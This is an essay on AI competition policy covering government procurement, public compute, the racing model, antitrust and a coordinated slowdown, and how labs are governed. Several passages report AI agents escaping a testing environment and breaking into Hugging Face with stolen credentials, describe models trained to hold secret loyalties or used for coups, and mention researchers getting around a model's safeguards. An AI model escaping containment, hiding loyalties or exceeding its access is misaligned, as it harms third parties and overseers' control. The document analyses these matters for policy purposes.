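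Lu and colleagues, some of whom led the work on SEA-LION and Apertus, set out seven criteria for deciding whether to build or buy AI: sovereignty; privacy, safety and security; cost; economic development; the country's talent, equipment and energy; fit with its languages and laws; and how quickly costs and capabilities are changing. There are also several options between buying and building.

| Option | What the government controls | When it makes sense |
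|---|---|---|
| Pay per token through an API | Its own software and records | It needs a quick start, use is light, and the data aren't sensitive |
| Rent a dedicated copy of a closed model | Where its data go and when the model changes | Use is heavy and steady |
| Connect a bought model to government files | The files and who can see them | Answers must come from local records |
| Adapt an open-weight model | The adapted model and where it runs | Existing models handle local languages or law badly |
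| Train from scratch | The data, the design and the finished model | It has a supercomputer and an experienced team, and no existing model will do |

Building AI requires chips, data and specialists at the start, then electricity, maintenance and salaries. Buying costs little at first, but the bill grows with use, and the supplier can raise its price once an agency depends on it. Lu and colleagues also count the cost of moving to another system later, and what a government could earn by charging companies to use its model.

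They give no formula, but the financial part of the comparison is simple. Let F be the yearly fixed cost of running its own model, *c* the extra cost per million tokens, and *p* the price of buying them. Building is cheaper when the government uses more than

F/(*p* − *c*) million tokens a year

Suppose F is $10 million, *c* is 50 cents and *p* is $5. The break-even point is then about 2.2 trillion tokens, enough to summarise more than 100 million of the lawyer's leases. If the market price halves, the break-even point rises to 5 trillion. Rapidly falling prices are therefore a strong financial reason to buy, or at least to wait.

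Waiting also has a downside, which Lu and colleagues call capability debt. A country that has never trained a model has no experienced staff when it wants to start. They suggest small early projects, such as tests in the national language, to keep open the option of training models later.

The framework doesn't weight its criteria, so two governments could apply it to the same facts and choose differently. Sovereignty deserves more weight than it might have had a year ago. In June 2026, customers everywhere lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of an order from Washington. The order would not have affected a government running its own copy of an open-weight model.

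A government can own a model that works poorly or that few people use. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because it gave unreliable advice. Lu and colleagues also cite a Menlo Ventures report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 percent of the business market for API access in 2025. Civil servants who already use those companies' models may ignore a weaker public one.

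### How government contracts pick winners

An agency normally publishes its requirements, scores the bids and signs a contract. The requirements can determine much of the outcome before anyone bids. If bidders must have a security clearance and several large past contracts, most young companies can't compete.

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Spreading the work over four companies kept the Pentagon from depending on one, but all four were already among the largest developers. The money is small for them. Even if OpenAI received the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4 percent of its current annual revenue. The clearances and experience may be worth more, because they help a company win the next contract.

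Governments can award smaller civil contracts without competition. OpenAI won its second Australian government contract after being the only company invited to bid, according to a report that Lu and colleagues cite. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their products for $1. A frontier developer can afford to make such an offer in the hope that staff will get used to its product. If an agency with 10,000 employees then renews at $20 a month per employee, it pays $2.4 million a year. A smaller rival can't afford to give away a year of computing for the same chance at a renewal.

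A government can also drop a supplier. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the order a month later. Anthropic still grew quickly that year, so a frontier developer can survive losing its government business, though a small company with one big public customer might not.

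France and Germany have used procurement to support a European supplier. In November 2025 they announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to build AI for public administration, hosted in European data centres. This gives Mistral a large customer that American companies might otherwise have won. It could also leave both governments dependent on two companies.

### What conditions could do

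Governments could get more competition for the same money by attaching conditions to public AI spending. Gahntz recommends this and finds that it would help in most of four possible futures for the AI market.

Interoperability is probably the cheapest condition for a government to attach to an AI contract. The contract can require a standard interface and let the agency take its instructions, records and test results to another supplier. Replacing the model is then routine and doesn't require the agency to rebuild its system.

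Using several suppliers costs more at first. Suppose one supplier would do a job for $100 million, while splitting it between two costs $106 million because some work is done twice. If having a second experienced bidder cuts the price of the next $100 million contract by 10 percent, the government saves $10 million, which more than covers the extra $6 million. The benefit disappears if staff have already built everything around one supplier's model, so the requirement to use several suppliers has to be in the first contract.

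Governments can increase the number of suppliers most by requiring the models they fund to be open. If taxpayers pay for most of a model's training, the contract can require the developer to publish the weights, and any host can then sell access to the model. Companies with valuable secrets may refuse to bid on those terms, so the requirement suits contracts to build research and public-service models better than contracts to use a company's existing frontier model.

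The EU's gigafactory rules show how easily conditions can weaken. Open Future found that hyperscalers may be a site's main customers, especially in the first phase, and that the services they sell from it may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. A bidder that relies on a few large customers must present a "clear, proportionate, and time-bound strategy" for finding others. A cap on the share of a site that one company may rent would be easier to enforce but would make the site harder to finance.

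### When the government owns shares

Governments sometimes take shares in the companies they fund. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support for the chip maker Intel, most of it grants already promised, into a stake of about 10 percent. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The French public investment bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral. Unlike sovereign wealth funds, which mostly seek a return, these investors also want to keep a domestic supplier in business.

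When a government takes shares in a company it subsidises, taxpayers gain if the company succeeds. The investment can also keep alive a company that adds competition at a concentrated layer, as Intel might if it became a viable alternative to TSMC. But a government with a stake has a reason to protect that company from its rivals. If new competition cuts the company's value by $50 billion, a government with 10 percent loses $5 billion, even if customers gain much more. Having the stake managed by officials who don't award contracts or enforce competition law would reduce this conflict.

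### Waste, old chips and the same suppliers

The case for public provision is strongest where companies have little reason to serve people. Academic research and languages with few speakers bring in little revenue, and researchers who test companies' models shouldn't have to ask those companies for computing time. Demand for research computing in the United States is growing faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*.

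It is much harder to say who will fill a gigafactory. Hess and Sieker found only one European developer, Mistral, that might train models on that scale. Mistral has since announced its own data centres in Sweden and near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Hess told Science|Business that training frontier models at the sites was "no longer really on the table", at least in the short term. Hess and Sieker would instead have the sites serve many smaller customers and offer them technical help as well as chips. The Commission replies that European companies want computing power protected by European law, which is a reason to use the sites even if American clouds have spare capacity.

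Idle time raises the cost of each hour a chip is used. An H100 bought for $34,000 and used constantly for four years costs about 97 cents an hour, before electricity. If it is busy only 30 percent of the time, each hour of use costs $3.23.

Chips also age while a project waits for permits and power. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* warns that equipment ordered now could be outdated before the sites open. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, suggests buying chips after their price has begun to fall. That would suit universities and small companies, which rarely need the newest chips, but it rules out competing at the frontier. The EU's two-phase plan partly protects against outdated equipment, since operators can choose newer chips for the second phase.

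Neither approach ends Europe's dependence on its suppliers. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, Commission official Ceccarelli (2026) put Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100 percent. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, but American export rules could still override them. A public site can change who gets computing time and whose law protects the data, but most of the money for chips still goes to the same companies.

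CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that relying on Nvidia's chips wouldn't be fatal if users fully controlled the software that distributes work across the chips. But Nvidia has bought Run:ai, a leading maker of that software. The EU could grant computing time only for software that runs on chips from at least two companies. Operators could then replace Nvidia's chips in the second phase if AMD or a European designer offered something better.

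## Does safety call for fewer providers or more?

Governments that fund AI developers or protect rivals' access to the market are trying to increase the number of providers. Some safety researchers fear that more providers would create more chances for a disaster. Others are more afraid of one or two companies controlling the strongest AI.

### Fewer developers, less racing

A regulator can watch three developers more closely than twenty. If it has 60 inspectors, it can send 20 to each of three developers, but only three to each of twenty. This advantage shrinks if the government relies too heavily on the developers to punish them. If all its agencies depend on two developers, it will hesitate to shut either one down.

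Rivalry may also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level, *c*, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

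A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

If each team knows only its own skill, its best choice is

*s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Cutting precautions a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes victory more dangerous. With more rivals close behind, the same cut protects the team from more of them, so it is more tempting. A team with a skill of 0.8 and full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.4 against one rival and 0.16 against four.

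Averaging over all the possible skill levels gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Bitter rivals, skill matters little (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | Bitter rivals, skill matters more (μ = 4, *e* = 1) | Friendly rivals, skill matters little (μ = 1, *e* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 8% | 39% |
| 3 | 75% | 11% | 38% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 81% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the kind of contest and the hostility between rivals also matter. Five bitter rivals in a contest of skill are safer than two in a contest that rewards cutting corners. Among friendly rivals, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, because the best of three teams is probably more skilled than the best of two and so has room to take more precautions.

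Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the risk for two bitter rivals in the first column falls from 67 to 50 percent. This weakens the case for complete openness between developers. Sharing safety methods may help everyone, but a developer that sees its rivals' progress reports may learn exactly how many precautions it has to drop to win.

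The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no regulator, whereas real developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. It also implies that a team with no rivals would take every precaution, but a real monopolist might still cut corners to save money or because it didn't see the danger.

### How likely is one reckless release?

Even if rivalry had no effect on anyone's behaviour, more providers would mean more opportunities for a mistake. Suppose each one has a 5 percent chance of recklessly releasing a dangerous model, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one such release among *n* providers is

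1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 14 percent for three providers and 64 percent for twenty.

Real providers' mistakes are not independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had acted dangerously and unlawfully on the open web, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). The state attorneys general blame reinforcement learning, a training method the companies share, which rewards a model for reaching its goal and can teach it to pursue that goal recklessly.

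Mistakes with a shared cause tend to happen together. Suppose each provider has a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model. This includes a 2 percent chance that a flaw in common methods leads every provider to release one, and the rest of the risk is independent. The chance of at least one release is then 11 percent with three providers and 47 percent with twenty. If the whole 5 percent came from a common flaw, the chance would stay at 5 percent for any number of providers, but they would all fail together.

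Racing, by contrast, increases the risk. If competition among twenty providers raised each one's independent risk of a reckless release from 5 to 8 percent, the chance of at least one such release would be 81 percent.

The calculation also treats every provider as equally dangerous. Dozens of developers sell language models, but only a few work at the frontier. A developer a year behind mostly releases models with abilities that others have already studied and defenders have had time to prepare for. The argument therefore depends much more on the number of developers near the frontier than on the number in the market.

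Regulation can offset the added risk of having more providers, but it has to work very well. If three providers each carry a 5 percent risk, twenty would be as safe only if regulation cut the risk from each to about 0.8 percent.

### More developers, less power for each

People who seize power by force have always needed help from soldiers, officials, engineers and others who could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work.

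They describe three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace people with AI systems that obey only their leader. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped build. A small group could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

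Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on what future systems could do. An AI could enable one without malfunctioning, by perfectly obeying the wrong person, so better methods for making AI obedient could make the problem worse.

Having more developers makes a catastrophe more likely when one failure is enough to cause it, as with a reckless release, but less likely when all of them would have to fail. Suppose each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its model. If one developer supplies the army, the police and the courts, there is a 1 percent chance that all three are compromised. If each institution uses a different developer, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 3 percent, but the chance that all three are falls to one in a million.

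If every bank uses the same model to detect fraud, a criminal who finds a way past it can rob them all. Using several developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Twenty developers who train on similar data may therefore provide much less protection than twenty whose models make unrelated mistakes.

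A lack of competition could also do economic harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that AI suppliers with market power could leave people worse off by lowering wages without lowering prices enough to make up for it. If a worker costs an employer $40 an hour and an AI system can do the same work for $5 of computing, a monopolist could charge $38. The employer would still replace the worker but would save only $2, so its customers would see almost no benefit. If competing developers charged $6, the employer would save $34, and competition with other employers would push it to pass much of that on to customers, including people who had lost their jobs.

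Prices for most AI models are falling steeply, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet. It is a reason to worry about decisions that would remove the competition driving prices down, including safety rules that only one or two companies could meet.

### Access and control are different things to spread

Letting more people use powerful models helps with some dangers, and letting more companies build them helps with others, but either can also make some dangers worse.

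| Danger | Giving more people access | Adding frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a dangerous model carelessly | Little effect | Raises the risk unless they all follow a good standard |
| A customer misuses a model | Raises the risk | Raises the risk if newcomers have weak safeguards |
| Somebody hides a secret loyalty in a model | Little effect, unless auditors can examine it | Creates more opportunities, but each affects fewer institutions |
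| A small group alone has the strongest AI | Lowers the risk for as long as access lasts | Lowers the risk |
| A monopolist keeps prices high | Little effect | Lowers the risk |

This leaves room for a compromise in which a few closely supervised developers build frontier models and many organisations can use them. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and independent auditors could have access to models as strong as the government's. But the developer could withdraw that access, as Anthropic could with its selected customers for Mythos, and a coup would give somebody a reason to do so.

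A compromise of this kind therefore needs guarantees which neither a chief executive nor a president can cancel alone. It also needs a way to stop the few developers from racing each other, and competition law makes that difficult.

### How antitrust law treats a joint slowdown

Any developer may lawfully slow down by itself, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between companies. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", considering whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

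Safety doesn't fit easily into that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Under its reasoning, companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and have to take that argument to Congress instead.

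Authorities have also acted against rivals who agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Rivals who agreed to slow AI development would also be limiting how fast they improve their products, though their aim would be to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreements made cars dirtier.

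How much a safety agreement between developers restricts competition depends on its details. Developers could probably share a method for detecting escaped agents, since each could still compete as hard as it liked. A shared safety test is harder to judge because its designers might choose one that their rivals would fail. A promise not to train a stronger model for a year looks most like a limit on output.

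### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that those who signed their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, the same pressure that keeps developers from slowing down alone in the racing model.

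OpenAI's Sam Altman was moving in the same direction. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said society might need time to "harden" against new AI capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the whole AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm that took over the entire internet. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone, but the other parts needed cooperation between companies and between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two for safety research before models became critically capable could greatly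 reduce the risk.

Altman committed OpenAI to one of the proposals the same day, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

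In their complaint, the subscribers object to a "shortcut" in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They treat the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

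Proving an agreement may be difficult. Four executives who publicly support an idea on the same day haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and courts normally require more than similar behaviour. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so the companies' lawyers now have to consider the legal risk of every safety meeting.

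### Would an exemption help?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. President Trump said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy".

A pause in AI development risks protecting the leading developers from competition. If they agree to stop for a year and everyone else has to stop too, they keep their lead. If the agreement binds only the leaders, smaller and foreign developers can catch up, and the leaders will be under pressure to start again. A pause that works therefore tends to keep the market as it is, which is a good reason to give the decision to a public body that doesn't profit from the result.

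The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption for AI, but most saw value in guidance from the competition authorities. The experts are anonymous and the Chamber chose them, so their answers are more useful for the arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

Some experts thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety work from a cartel. One pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that the authorities lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that doing so may be illegal after the engineers' case. That expert preferred guidance because the authorities can easily change or withdraw it, whereas a law may outlast the technology it was written for. A third argued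 for regulating AI in advance rather than relying mainly on cooperation or an exemption.

The experts' preferred answer would fill a gap. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Until they publish replacements, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan.

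But a letter wouldn't have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Only Congress or the courts can protect a company from their lawsuits. Congress already gives joint research partial protection. Under a 1984 law that it later extended to standard-setting bodies, companies that register a project are judged under the rule of reason and face ordinary rather than triple damages. A similar law for AI safety could cover shared tests and incident reports without covering a joint pause.

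EU competition chief Teresa Ribera sees competition as part of the protection against AI risk and has also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official was more open-minded and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

Ribera's position makes the most sense for risks that customers can see. A bank can leave a developer whose agents delete its files, so competition rewards reliability. Competition does much less to protect people who aren't customers. When agents attacked Hugging Face, it couldn't protect itself by taking its business elsewhere.

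### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI.

The one-page accord sets out four voluntary steps, which Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as layers of controls and auditing. They include strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

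Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalty for a company that breaks it, though it says turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Trump also planned to appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord carries little antitrust risk because each company hires its own auditor and nobody promises to slow down. For the same reason, it does little about racing. A developer that spends an extra three months addressing an auditor's concerns can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Altman said that day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model, and the company had just halted a release over safety concerns. In the racing model, such restraint becomes harder to keep up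 as rivals get closer.

Mandatory reviews would put every developer under the same pressure, but opponents blocked a bill that would have required them. State officials want Congress to go further than the accord. Twenty-six state and territorial attorneys general wrote in a letter dated 23 September that "unchecked AI endangers Americans and could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). New York's Letitia James led the group, which included at least one Republican.

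The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses with findings made public, and safety leaders who don't have to maximise profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development, and they opposed any federal law that would override state laws. Under their plan, governments would set the pace, so companies wouldn't need a private agreement that antitrust law might forbid.

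Their last demand could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A company that sells in every state may have to follow many different sets of rules, and a large company can more easily afford the lawyers this requires.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei answered in August that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune (2026)).

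Compliance costs can favour large companies. If testing, audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion, but 20 percent for a developer with revenue of $50 million.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence from another industry. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest, and concentration rose by 17 percent. But the GDPR covers small companies as well as large ones, so it is a better guide to the effects of rules that don't exempt small companies than to the effects of frontier AI rules.

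The main AI laws do use thresholds. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For a developer at that revenue threshold, the same $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and has no such revenue test.

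Nearly all the companies that build on other developers' models fall far below both the European and Californian thresholds. At the rate of useful work in the gigafactory example, the 10²⁵ operations of the European threshold take about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million in computing, and one at the Californian threshold costs about $140 million. Apertus, the Swiss public model, falls just under the European threshold.

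These thresholds protect most small developers today, but a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computation every year, a training run that costs $14 million today will cost about $2.6 million in five years. Unless officials raise the threshold, companies far behind the frontier could then face rules written for OpenAI.

The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing when it is about a rule's requirements than about the cost of complying. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps cheap generics off the market. It cites his warning about open-source models and his wish to let the government block models that fail independent tests.

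Such a test would affect open and closed developers differently. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier and put the model back on sale within weeks. A developer of open-weight models can't rely on a classifier, because users can run the model without it. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private. The test might still be justified, since nobody can recall a published model, but it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

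Legislators can reduce that advantage without giving up the test. They can limit the test to a few severe dangers, publish the pass mark, and have government experts run it at public expense, so that a small developer doesn't need its own team of biologists. Officials who don't work for a competitor should also decide who passes. The attorneys general have called for expert federal oversight of testing, which would allow all of this, while the accord leaves each company to find and pay its own auditor.

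## Who takes part in these decisions, and who is left out?

People can take part in a decision about AI in three ways. A few can make the decision, like a company board that approves a data centre. Others can only block it, like a city council that can refuse to permit the data centre but can't make the company build something else. Most people can at best send comments, which the decision-maker is free to ignore.

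### Who controls the companies?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. At four leading AI companies, outside shareholders can't choose most of the board.

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Who else inside the company can block something |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody with comparable votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Either founder, by siding with the other shareholders |
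| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders, on general shareholder votes; a board committee and the staff, on one of the trust's directors |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation's safety committee, on safety-related decisions |

Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each. In 2025 they gave him about 61 percent of Meta's votes, although he owned about 13 percent of the company. Page and Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's votes. Other shareholders can speak at meetings and propose resolutions, but they cannot pass any that the founders oppose. Such arrangements are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

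Anthropic divides control between its founders and its trust. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders fill the other three with their 50.1 percent of the general vote. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares have no general vote, so any influence they have comes mainly from their contracts.

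The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it doesn't fully control one of those seats, held by a "designated" director. If the trust tries to fill that seat, or to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the matter, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. This exemption allows a founder to serve on a committee that can limit the trust's power.

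This guarantees the trust three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That slightly overstates their power, since they can refuse a director but not choose one in the trust's place. But an empty seat can matter. In October 2026 the trust had yet to fill one of its four seats, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

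Sources disagree about what else the trust can do. Shortly before Anthropic published its filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes the original 2023 design, mentions a right to advance notice of certain major actions, a much weaker power than a veto. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check these accounts against it.

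The trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the trust elects them. The four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat is empty.

The founders lose their special share, and the control it gives them, if for 90 days fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can't replace all of their directors at once. The trust would still choose a majority of the board.

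### What the states got from OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic, because it appoints every director. It owns about 26 percent of the company but could sell its entire stake and still keep control through a special share, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

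The Foundation holds this position partly because of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise how nonprofits use their assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to restructure its business in 2025, they could have sued to stop it, and they used that threat to obtain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists protection for charitable assets, priority for safety and a promise to stay in California. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

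The people who apply these rules are their weak point, because the Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. OpenAI had to add one director who served only the Foundation, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees at Anthropic. That brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. A director on both boards may have to veto, on the Foundation's behalf, a product launch they had approved for the company.

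The states can still act when these internal checks fail. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the Foundation and the company of endangering the public in the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. OpenAI's safety committee could have demanded better precautions, but it could act only on what it knew. Delaware has subpoenaed the company a year after approving its new structure, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Separately, 42 state attorneys general are investigating how OpenAI handles user data and protects users, including children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

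The Foundation also decides who benefits from a great deal of money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it can't quickly turn into grants.

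### When formal power fails

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within four days and that most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. The employees and investors had no formal vote on the decision, but they could pressure the board into reversing it.

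Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see a pattern in this and compare it with the case of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

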